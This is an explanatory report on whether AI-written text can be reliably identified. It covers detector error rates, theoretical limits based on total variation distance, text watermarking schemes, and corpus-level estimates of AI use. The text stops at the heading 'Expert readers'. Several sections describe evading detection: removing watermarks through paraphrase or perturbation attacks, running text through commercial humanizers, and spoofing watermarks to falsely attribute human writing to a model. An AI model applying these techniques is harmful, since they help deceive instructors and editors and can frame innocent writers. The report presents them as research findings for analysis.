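# What happens if AI-written text can never be reliably identified

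## What it means to know where a text came from

Large language models are programs that generate prose a word or so at a time, and since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 almost anyone can use one. Teachers, editors, courts and the companies that train new models now often want to know whether a given text came from a person, an AI system or both. Determining this is called attribution. A text's provenance is the history of how it came to exist, along with any record of that history. Synthetic text is text generated by a language model, and a detector is software that estimates from the wording alone whether a text is synthetic. Researchers disagree about whether detectors can keep working as models improve, and about what schools, courts and readers should do if detectors can't.

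Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an undergraduate who hands in a biology essay that is fluent and perhaps a little too orderly. The instructor pastes it into a detector, which labels it "98% AI-generated". If the course forbids AI help, what can the instructor conclude about the student?

Teachers can't yet learn much from a detector's percentage, because companies define it differently. GPTZero, which makes one of the best-known detectors, defines it as confidence that a label (AI, mixed or human) fits the document as a whole, so "100% AI" does not mean that a model wrote every sentence. The company separated the labels from the share of synthetic sentences because, as it points out, a bare "50%" could mean either an even chance that the text is synthetic or a text that is half synthetic. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines the percentage as the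 amount of "qualifying" text that probably came from a model. According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view*, only long-form prose counts, so the percentage is not a share of the whole essay. Neither company's percentage is the probability that a student cheated, and both companies tell teachers not to base a decision on the score alone.

### Three tasks that look like one

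Schnell separates three tasks that the percentage does not distinguish. Classification sorts a text by whether it looks more like human or machine writing. Attribution establishes the process that produced it. Certification establishes that a particular person wrote it under known conditions.

In the biology class, a detector can do classification by comparing the essay's wording with a great deal of other prose. Attribution means finding out how the essay was written, including whether the student pasted in a model's draft or wrote her own and had a model tidy the grammar. Certification is harder still. If her flatmate wrote the essay unaided, a perfect detector would correctly classify it as human prose, even though the student didn't write it.

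Schnell adds that whether a student broke the rules is a separate question. A student can clearly be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help, or can have used a grammar tool that the course allows. New evidence is needed at each step from "this resembles machine prose" to "a model produced it", then to "this student used a model", and then to "this student broke the rules". The detector's 98% figure is evidence about the resemblance and, if its makers tested it on essays of this kind, about the source, but not about what the rules allowed.

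### Where the evidence comes from

Detectors rely on wording, as do readers who think they know a model's habits. General-purpose models can now detect AI text too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, found that the strongest ones match the specialised detector Pangram when given a text and a plain prompt.

A watermark is a statistical signal that a model's provider adds to its output. When several next words would work equally well, a secret key settles the choice, and anyone who holds the key can later check a passage for the signal. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has marked text from its Gemini products this way since 2024 and that Anthropic announced the same for its Claude models in August 2026, when the EU's AI Act began to require marking. The signal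 mostly survives light edits, but a thorough paraphrase removes it.

A watermark also reveals less about a text's origin than people tend to assume. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The absence of a mark is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several possible reasons for a clean result, including a very short passage, heavy paraphrase, and a model that predates the marking. Text from another company's model would also carry no Claude mark.

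Providers could also keep logs of everything their models generate and search them for a suspect passage, though each log would cover only one provider's models. The EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content leaves such logging optional, according to the law firm Freshfields.

The remaining evidence comes from people and records. Signed text carries a cryptographic signature that shows which key approved the text and that nobody has changed it since. A process record is whatever the writer kept while working, such as drafts, notes, edit histories or keystroke logs. An instructor can also watch a student write in a supervised exam, or question her about an essay afterwards. Her answers give new evidence of what she understands, which may be what the instructor wanted all along, but they don't establish how the essay was written.

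### Two ways to be wrong

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as synthetic. Its false-negative rate is the share of synthetic texts that it fails to flag. A single "accuracy" figure combines both kinds of error, so an innocent student can't tell from it how likely the detector is to flag their work.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured the false-positive and false-negative rates of three detectors, using the versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages by established writers, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. All three missed 1% or less of the AI-written passages that came from a short, plain prompt. Epoch then gave each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed between 10% and 18% of these imitations, and about a quarter or more of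 those in scientific writing. Imitating an author this way needs no special software, and at these rates a cheat might risk it. Epoch did not test paraphrasing tools or manual editing.

Raising the score at which a detector flags text protects more innocent writers but lets more synthetic text through.

To work out the probability that a flagged essay is synthetic, the instructor also needs the base rate, which is the share of synthetic texts among those being checked. A flag from the same detector is much less likely to be correct in a class where hardly anyone uses a model than in one where half the students do. Instructors can't learn the base rate from the essay itself, and most can only guess at it.

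### "AI-written" has no sharp edge

A lot of current writing is neither human nor synthetic, though all of this assumes that each text is one or the other. A student drafts an essay and has a model correct the grammar. Another takes a model's outline and writes every sentence herself. A researcher writes in Portuguese and a model translates the text into English. The translation carries a full watermark because the model picked every word, although every idea is the researcher's. Some people work through a long exchange with a model, taking some suggestions and rejecting others, until no one could say who wrote which sentence.

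Knowing who wrote a text's words may not end a dispute about it. In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated, and he replied, "Of course I used AI". His reply settled who wrote the words, but the dispute continued because the paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said that what counts is whether the piece reflects the author's own argument. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), who recount the episode in *IdeaLens*, note that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. They built a detector that predicts the source of a text's ideas from an outline of the text, ignoring the phrasing. It rated the op-ed's ideas as synthetic too, though the researchers call this a prediction and not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller worked.

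Their experiments measured the gap between words and ideas. After a model had made minor corrections to human essays, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of them and IdeaLens 0.5%. When people wrote 50 stories from scratch, following outlines of stories that a model had invented, Pangram flagged 8% and IdeaLens 68%. The detectors measure different properties, so these results don't show that either was wrong. A school has to decide which property its rule is about.

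Even a complete record of how a text was written does not settle whether it is AI-generated, because the answer also depends on the definition. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write in an editor that logged every edit, prompt and model response, and kept 362 texts. On average, about half of a text's words came from a model, and the text switched between human and machine more than twenty times. The researchers then applied competing definitions of "AI-generated" from a list of seven. One counts a document as AI-generated if a model produced at least half of it. Another counts a sentence only if the writer had asked the model for more than polishing. They measured the detector Pangram by its F1 score, which combines how much a detector catches with how often its flags are right and has a maximum of 1. Pangram scored 0.93 under the first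 definition and 0.25 under the second, although the writing histories were the same.

Schnell has a compact way to write this down. Let $Z$ be the full history of a document, $X$ the finished text, and $g$ the rule that turns a history into a label, so that

$$Y = g(Z).$$

A detector predicts $Y$ from $X$ alone. It can be very accurate and still be useless to a school whose own $g$ differs from the one used for the training data. Even experts choose $g$ differently. The lightest edits in one public benchmark change a median of 2% of a text's words, and the benchmark labels the result AI prose. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues chose not to score it on such documents. The cut-offs are conventions. Pangram's May 2026 version counted a score of up to 0.25 as human and one of 0.75 or more as AI, with two grades of assistance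 in between.

Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, treat the lack of an agreed definition as a main reason to doubt detection in practice. That seems partly right. A vague definition makes a detector's score hard to interpret, but text written entirely by a model is synthetic under almost any definition, so the lack of an agreed one wouldn't explain a detector's failure to identify it.

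### The supposition

This report assumes that plainer kind of failure, in which, from some date on, nobody who has only a finished text can reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and no later method restores the ability. "Nobody" includes people using detectors, expert readers and holders of watermark keys. "Reliably" means well enough to act on in a single case. A careless student might still paste in the model's closing offer of further help, but an instructor could not count on that, and an essay without such slips would give no clue either way. Watermarks fail too, because a writer can remove the mark by paraphrasing or use a model that never added one.

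Other evidence of where a text came from still works, but none of it proves authorship. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved the words, though the holder may have signed a model's draft. An identity check shows that a real person controls an account, but that person may paste in AI-written text. Supervised writing shows what a student produced in that room, not whether she wrote the essay she did at home. A record of the writing process is only as reliable as the conditions under which it was made, since a patient cheat can retype an AI draft by hand. A provider's log can confirm a word-for-word match with a model's output, but the lack of a match is not evidence that a person wrote the text.

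Detectors can often identify AI-written text today. On a collection of more than 36,000 documents, Desai and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully synthetic texts. Among 9,687 English texts of trustworthy human origin, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. Epoch's style imitations show a real gap in the detectors of June 2026, but it might close by June 2027.

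If AI-written text can't be reliably identified yet but might be later, a university can keep a doubtful essay and test it again, and a student who cheats still risks being caught. Detection has improved so far. On the sample that Desai's team used to compare models over time, OpenAI's GPT-4o of 2024 judged the source of the prose with 55% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in 2026. If the failure is permanent, later tests will never reliably show whether AI wrote the stored essay.

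If AI-written text could never be reliably identified, detectors would also be hard to check. Epoch could trust that its human passages were human because archived copies or publication dates placed them before ChatGPT, but new writing can't be verified that way. When Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, Desai's team could not say whether the flags were errors or the articles were AI-written, because no one could verify who wrote them. To get new samples that were certainly human, researchers would have to watch people write, as Dycke's team did.

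Poor benchmark results for today's detectors can't show that AI-written text will never be reliably identified, because that claim also covers detectors nobody has built yet. Showing it would take an argument that human and AI wording will eventually overlap too much for any detector to separate them. Geng and Poibeau offer part of that argument. They think some of the difficulties are unavoidable because models are getting closer to human prose while people pick up the models' habits. But they also expect that human and AI text will never become identical, and a small lasting difference may be enough for a good detector.

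People respond to the claim that AI-written text can never be reliably identified in roughly five ways. Some reject it, expecting models to keep leaving traces that better detectors can find. Others would verify people instead of inspecting text, so that readers at least know a human is behind an account. A third group would sign text or record how it was written, to preserve evidence of its origin that the finished text does not contain. A fourth would judge text on its merits, whatever its origin, and hold a named person answerable for it. The most pessimistic expect trust in writing to decline whatever anyone does.

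## The case that detection must fail

The argument that detectors must fail starts from the overlap between human and AI writing. If a person and a model could each have written the same essay, word for word, no one can tell from the essay alone which of them did. This overlap puts a statistical limit on how accurate any detector can be.

### The best possible detector

Schnell derives the limit from a thought experiment with two lotteries. The human lottery draws an essay $x$ with probability $P_H(x)$, and the AI lottery draws it with probability $P_A(x)$. A coin toss decides which lottery supplies the essay, and a detector has to identify the source. If the detector is given the exact values of both probabilities for every essay, its best strategy is to name whichever source was more likely to produce the one it received.

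That strategy still goes wrong whenever the less likely source produced the essay. Each essay therefore adds half of the smaller probability to the average error, where the half comes from the coin toss:

$$R_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x), P_A(x)\}.$$

The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the two lotteries are on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the lotteries give to any set of essays, and it equals half the sum of $|P_H(x) - P_A(x)|$ over all essays. Since $\min\{a,b\} = \frac{1}{2}(a + b - |a-b|)$ and each lottery's probabilities add up to 1, the sum of the minima is $1 - \text{TV}$. So

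$$R_{\text{best}} = \frac{1 - \text{TV}}{2}.$$

Suppose only three essays exist. People write them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The smaller probabilities for each essay are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7. The total variation distance is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the best detector is wrong 35% of the time. A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help, because the best detector already uses the exact probabilities for both sources.

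Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a related limit on AUROC, a common measure of how well a detector's scores separate synthetic texts from human ones. A detector gives each text a score, and its user chooses a cut-off above which to flag texts. Each cut-off gives a false-positive rate and a true-positive rate, which is the share of synthetic texts that the detector flags. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every cut-off, and AUROC is the area under that curve. This area equals the probability that a random synthetic text scores higher than a random human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

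The proof is short. At any cut-off, the flagged texts form a set, so the two lotteries' probabilities for that set differ by at most TV. The true-positive rate therefore can't exceed the false-positive rate plus TV. On the plot, the curve has to stay below a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The corner above that line is a triangle with two sides of length $1 - \text{TV}$. Removing it from a square of area 1 leaves

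$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\text{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible average error | Most synthetic text caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% | 91% |

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 between human and AI text, detection is barely better than a coin toss. At 0.9, a detector can have an almost perfect AUROC and still misclassify one text in twenty. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a good detector should catch 90% of synthetic text while flagging 1% of human text, which requires a TV of at least 0.89.

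These figures are upper limits, and for many pairs of sources even the best detector falls short of them. The proof applies even if people write differently from one another, because $P_H$ can describe a single novelist and $P_A$ a model imitating her. Epoch tested something close to this with its style imitations.

### Why the distance might shrink

The bound holds for any value of TV, so predicting that detection will fail also requires a forecast that TV will become small. Sadasivan and colleagues note that their result does not mean detection will necessarily fall to chance level.

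The way language models are trained gives a decent reason to expect their prose to become more like human prose. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of mostly human text. A model that did this perfectly would assign every passage the same probability as it has in human writing, and the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions would be zero.

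Sadasivan and colleagues looked for the trend in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. They trained a classifier to tell human from synthetic passages of 25 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and subtracted its false-positive rate from its true-positive rate. The difference can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text, so it gives a lower bound on TV. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the estimate fell as the models grew. Among three GPT-3 models, the most capable came closest to ordinary web text, though the middle one was further from it than the weakest. This is weak evidence that detection will fail permanently, because the passages were very short and the models are now old. The lower bound can also fall when the classifier does worse, even if TV hasn't changed.

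Chat assistants complicate the trend because developers train them further to be helpful and polite, which can make their prose less like ordinary human writing. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which commercial detectors classified text from base models, which haven't had this extra training, as human. If this result holds generally, detectors partly rely on a style that the extra training produces, which providers could change and people running their own models could avoid.

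TV can also shrink if people write more like models. Someone who reads model prose at work all day, or learns academic English by accepting a model's corrections, may start to write that way unaided. Schnell describes human and AI writing as "two moving families", since models, prompts and people's habits all change. They needn't become more alike, since some writers might avoid whatever sounds like a chatbot.

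*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a University of Notre Dame study, found a change consistent with people writing more like models, though the change has another possible cause. The study covered 642 English abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Just under half dated from 2013–15 and the rest from 2023–25. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the older abstracts, but Pangram flagged 15% of the newer ones and GPTZero 9%. Among the newer abstracts, Pangram flagged 2% of those in chemistry and 27% of those in theology.

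Some of the recent authors probably used AI without saying so, and some may have absorbed its style. Nobody recorded how they worked, so the study can't separate the two groups. Epoch's low false-positive rates don't help separate them either, because its human passages predate ChatGPT.

Detectors can become useless in a single case while TV is still far above zero. Once it falls below about 0.89, no detector can meet the standard that Sadasivan and colleagues propose. Current results put TV for ordinary text well above that. In tests by Desai's team, Pangram caught 97% of AI-written texts with no false flags, which implies a TV of roughly 0.97 or more for texts like those tested.

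That estimate doesn't apply to every other kind of text. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built detectors from 30 measurable features of language, such as vocabulary and repetition. On a benchmark heavy in fiction, their best detectors reached an F1 score of 0.97. Performance dropped substantially when the genre or the generating model changed, and the most important features differed between benchmarks. These were simple classifiers, and commercial detectors may generalize better. Still, a detector for general use has to handle any pairing of writer and model, including pairings where TV is low.

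### How a watermark hides in word choice

A provider can push the distributions apart with a watermark instead of waiting to see whether they converge. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one such scheme. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. As a result, the model tends to pick a green word when several would do, but the boost makes almost no difference when only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

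To test a passage, a checker rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. The checker needs the rule for making the lists but not the model. If the lists split the vocabulary evenly, a writer who doesn't know them will land on green about half the time. For $T$ tokens of which $G$ are green, the test measures how far $G$ is from that expectation, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}.$$

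Without a watermark, a 200-token passage has an expected 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. If the checker finds 140, then $z = 40/7.1$, or about 5.7. Chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 100 million passages. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when $z$ is above 4, which at this length means at least 129 green tokens. That threshold should wrongly flag about 3 human texts in 100,000. On watermarked 200-token passages from a small open model, the average count was about 160 and the test caught 98.4%. Most misses were predictable passages, including text that the model had memorised.

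None of this contradicts the theorem, because the watermark raises TV for anyone who can run the test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later argued that even unwatermarked AI text can in principle be told apart from human text. Software picks a model's words with a pseudorandom generator, so each prompt can produce only a limited set of texts, and a person is extremely unlikely to write one of them by accident. On that view, TV is already close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that no practical detector could exploit this without knowing the generator's starting number, which a writer can randomise. They proved that the bound still holds, with a negligible correction, for any detector that runs in a feasible amount of time. Their reply seems right for anyone who has only the finished text.

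Companies now use other schemes that also work through word choice. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Claude's watermark builds on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested its own scheme, textGrain, on psychology passages and detected the mark in about 80% of those with 200 tokens and 95% of those with 400, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection was substantially worse on mathematics, as the theory predicts, because a proof leaves less choice of words. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

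### Why watermarks don't rescue attribution

A watermark exists only if whoever runs the model adds it. Rijo notes that OpenAI's mark is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, while customers who build on its models elsewhere have to opt in. Anthropic plans to mark text from its new models worldwide, but in August 2026 it was still working on support for older ones. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a harder problem because the person running one also controls the software that picks the words and can leave the watermark out. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that marking may do little to prevent misuse unless all powerful models carry it.

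Even a universal watermark would have to survive attempts to remove it. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks, which survive copying and perhaps a specified amount of editing, from strong ones, which would survive any attack by someone with limited computing power unless the attack badly damaged the text. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

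The attack requires a "quality oracle", some way to judge whether a changed answer is as good as the original. It also requires a "perturbation oracle", a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality and can eventually lead from one good answer to almost any other. With both, the attacker can very probably reach an answer that is at least as good as the original and has no watermark. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or need to know which watermarking scheme the provider uses.

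A watermark test that rarely flags unmarked writing can flag only a small share of all the good answers to a question. Someone who changes a marked essay enough, while keeping it good, will almost certainly end up with one the test doesn't flag. The new essay can differ in meaning from the old one, since a student needs only an essay that would get the same grade.

Both assumptions look plausible for ordinary essays. A model that can write a good essay can usually grade one, and Zhang and colleagues expect better models to make the attacker's job easier. The second assumption is harder to verify because it concerns the whole space of good answers. It fails when a question has exactly one acceptable answer, but such an answer can't carry a watermark anyway. In their experiments, the attack removed the watermarks of three published schemes from the output of a small open model. For the green-list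 scheme, the average $z$ fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the originals only slightly better.

Zhang and colleagues point out that even weak watermarks make cheating less convenient and can help keep synthetic text out of training data. They will catch many people who copy and paste, but those with the strongest reasons to hide their use of AI are the most likely to have removed the watermark.

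Finding a watermark also doesn't prove that a model wrote the text, because people can forge one, which researchers call spoofing. Sadasivan and colleagues learned enough about one scheme's green lists, just by querying the model, to write a sensible passage by hand that scored 4.4 on the test. The cut-off was 4, so the checker would have attributed their writing to the model. They were considering attackers who want to embarrass a provider with offensive text, but the same method could frame a writer for using AI. They also spoofed detectors that search a provider's stored outputs for similar passages. Newer schemes may be harder to forge.

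### Polished and humanized text

Karr and colleagues also tested what happens when a model rewrites real prose. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish each of their 642 abstracts, once using only the abstract and once using the full article as well, and then write a new abstract from the article. Finally, they ran everything through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites synthetic text to keep detectors from flagging it. The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged, with 2013–15 before the slash and 2023–25 after it.

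| Version of the abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% / 15% | 0% / 9% |
| Polished from the abstract alone | 64% / 80% | 38% / 49% |
| Newly written from the article | 97% / 97% | 84% / 85% |
| All AI rewrites, after the humanizer | 1.5% / 3.4% | 4.0% / 3.9% |

Detectors that caught most of the fully synthetic abstracts missed at least 96% of the AI rewrites after the humanizer had processed them. Authors who had a model polish their own abstracts were far more likely to be flagged than those who ran synthetic abstracts through a humanizer.

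The flags on polished abstracts aren't clearly mistakes. Gemini was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, so it did more than correct grammar, and a detector designed to find a model's wording correctly found it. Karr and colleagues also studied short published abstracts, not student essays, and tested one humanizer against the detector versions of the time. They didn't check whether humanizing the abstracts changed their meaning.

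A later audit suggests that the same humanizer, Undetectable AI, no longer does so well. Wang and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026, on which seven commercial detectors scored 33 synthetic texts, each rewritten by 11 commercial humanizers. Undetectable AI's output averaged a 13% probability of being human, but the best-performing tool's output averaged 96%, so at least one humanizer could still evade the detectors. The texts and settings differ from those at Notre Dame, so it's not certain that detectors caught up with Undetectable AI, but a result about one humanizer evidently goes out of date quickly.

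Humanizers often damage the text they rewrite. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases came through intact, and every tool altered or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the damage was to quoted phrases, many of them sample wordings where a change does little harm, but 10 of the 11 tools also altered a number or name in at least a fifth of documents. The attacker in Zhang's theorem checks the quality of every change, and these products evidently don't check enough. They found no reliable link between how well a tool evaded detectors and how much it damaged the text, so the errors may just come from poor workmanship that better tools will fix.

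Evading today's detectors doesn't prove that TV is low, because a different detector might still find a difference. Wang and colleagues tested this with prose from US federal agencies, AI rewrites of it, and the same rewrites after processing by an open humanizer. Four established detectors separated the humanized versions from the human originals with AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.69. Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a list of options, reached 0.86 when simply asked who had produced the text. At a cut-off that flagged 5% of the human originals, it caught 57% of the humanized versions, which puts TV for these texts at roughly 0.5 or more. An instructor still couldn't rely on Jev to accuse a student, because at the obvious cut-off of 50% it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

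## The case that detection can keep working

The statistical limit on detectors applies to a single text. Someone with hundreds of texts from the same source can detect AI writing much more reliably, because a difference too small to notice in one passage adds up over many. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues made this point in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. They accept the limit but argue that detection stays possible as long as human and AI writing differ at all.

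### How a small difference adds up

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, even the best detector misclassifies about 45% of single texts. But a TV of 0.1 also means that a model's passages fall into some set 10 percentage points more often than human passages do. Suppose the set contains 55% of the model's passages and 45% of human passages. Given $n$ passages that all come from one source, a checker can count how many fall into the set and answer "AI" if more than half do.

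This test goes wrong only when the observed share strays at least 5 points from the source's average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations can stray, puts the probability of that at no more than

$$e^{-2n(0.05)^2} = e^{-n/200}.$$

To keep each error rate below 1%, $n$ has to exceed $200 \ln 100$, or about 920 passages. Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and about 540 would probably be enough in this example. The required number grows with $1/\text{TV}^2$, as in the theorem Chakraborty and colleagues prove for the best possible detector. By the same bound, the counting test needs 37 passages at a TV of 0.5 and about 92,000 at 0.01.

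Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a suspected bot on Twitter. An account that posts 30 times a day supplies 920 passages in about a month. But a student may hand in only ten essays a year, and with ten passages the counting test would still be wrong about 38% of the time.

Cutting one essay into sentences doesn't solve this, because the sentences share a topic, a writer and perhaps a prompt, so each repeats some of the evidence in the others. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for dependent passages, in which more dependence means more passages are required. Schnell adds that a longer text can't make the best detector worse, but that the detector's error isn't guaranteed to approach zero without further assumptions about how human and AI texts differ.

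In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two passages instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. That jump seems too large to come from doubling the evidence alone. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves, doubling the evidence would raise the AUROC only to about 81%, so the way they built the pairs may have helped.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the checker knows what human writing from this particular account would look like. One person's ordinary style might put 55% of her posts in the suspicious set. After 920 posts the test would almost certainly call her a bot, and collecting more posts would make the mistake more likely. Posts from before ChatGPT would guard against this if the account has any. The assumption of a single source also fails if a person writes half of the posts and generates the rest.

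I expect platforms to keep some ability to find fully automated accounts even if the total variation distance between human and AI text becomes small, but this argument is almost no help to an instructor with only one essay.

### Estimating the synthetic share of a corpus

The same accumulation makes it possible to estimate how much of a large collection is synthetic without attributing any single document. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers. They took reviews from before ChatGPT as examples of human writing, then gave a model the same reviewing instructions to produce synthetic ones. From these they estimated how often each adjective turns up in sentences of either kind. If $P$ is the human distribution and $Q$ the AI one, a collection with a synthetic share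 $\alpha$ follows the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q.$$

The estimate is the value of $\alpha$ that makes the observed adjectives most probable. Liang and colleagues found that a model had written or substantially modified about 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024, and 16.9% for the language-processing conference EMNLP 2023. They found no significant sign of this in reviews for the *Nature* journals. The estimated share also rose in the last three days before a deadline, roughly as one would expect if tired reviewers were using ChatGPT.

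The weak point is $Q$, because nobody knows which models and prompts the real reviewers used. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that two studies using this general approach on the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 35% and 18%.

Holzwarth and colleagues avoid the need for synthetic samples by looking for excess vocabulary, meaning words that have become more common than their earlier trend predicts. One of their marker words is "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of the biomedical abstracts they studied, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Let $q$ be the observed share, $p$ the predicted one and $\beta$ the share of abstracts that a model wrote or edited. Even if every one of those contained "these", $\beta$ would have to satisfy

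$$\beta \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p} = \frac{0.17}{0.67} \approx 0.25.$$

So if the predicted 33% is right, at least a quarter of the abstracts had AI help. Using many marker words at once tightens the bound, because an AI-edited text is then almost sure to contain at least one of them. This raised the estimate to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. In simulations with known shares of AI-edited texts, the method was off by less than 2 percentage points.

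The 89% figure includes papers with signs of AI help anywhere in the text, so a single edited paragraph could be enough for a paper to be included. An earlier study, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), used only the raw gap between observed and predicted word frequencies. Its minimum estimate for 2024 abstracts was 13.5%, compared with the 31% that Holzwarth and colleagues now estimate for that year.

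These estimates give an editor the base rate of AI use, which a single manuscript can't supply, but they don't identify the authors who used it. They also depend on a description of human writing that becomes more outdated every year. If people pick up marker words such as "these" from chatbots, the method counts their own prose as AI-assisted, and if they avoid those words, it misses real AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are still small compared with direct editing, which seems reasonable for 2025 but will be harder to defend in 2035.

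### How well detectors do on single texts

In practice, good commercial detectors already identify most fully synthetic texts one at a time. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, tested four detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels. For each text, four models of the time wrote a counterpart of similar content and length.

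With a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human texts and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human texts and missed between 0.3% and 2.9% of the AI ones. An older open-source detector flagged 95% of the human texts, so a school that picks a free tool at random could wrongly accuse many students.

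Comparing detectors this way is a bit unfair, because a score of 0.5 means something different on each. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a "policy cap", which is the share of human texts an institution is willing to flag wrongly, such as 0.5%. The institution adjusts each detector's cut-off to stay within the cap on a set of human texts, then compares how much AI text each detector misses. A university that worries most about false accusations can choose a lower cap than a site filtering spam reviews.

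Even with false positives capped at 0.01%, the strictest cap tested, Pangram missed only about 1% of text from most models. GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly at that cap and much better at 1%. But the test used 1,992 human texts, so a detector could meet the 0.01% cap only by flagging none of them, and one with a true false-positive rate as high as 0.15% could do that by luck. Jabarian and Imas also chose the cut-offs using the same texts on which they measured performance, which makes every detector look slightly better than it is.

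Pangram's *AI Detector* page advertises "99.9%+ accuracy". That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't separate false positives from false negatives.

Epoch AI's test of the June 2026 versions, which used passages by 99 established writers, agrees with the Chicago results on ordinary text. For style imitations, the overall miss rates of 10% to 18% conceal large differences between genres:

| Detector | Fiction imitations missed | Blog imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
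|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 5% | 19% | 29% |

Pangram's worst result was on scientific prose by Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it missed 16 of 33 passages. Scientific prose may be harder to detect because it leaves less room for a personal voice, though Epoch didn't test why. Counting "mixed" verdicts as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

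Well-known authors aren't typical of the people institutions check, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram also had low false-positive rates on real application essays from before ChatGPT. Those rates count only essays labeled "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose roughly tenfold.

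Detectors are much less useful for enforcing rules about partial AI help. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that when a model had polished human-written peer reviews, Pangram classified 74.7% of them as human, while GPTZero classified only 10.5% as human. A conference that used Pangram to enforce a ban on all AI help would miss most of these reviews.

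### Expert readers

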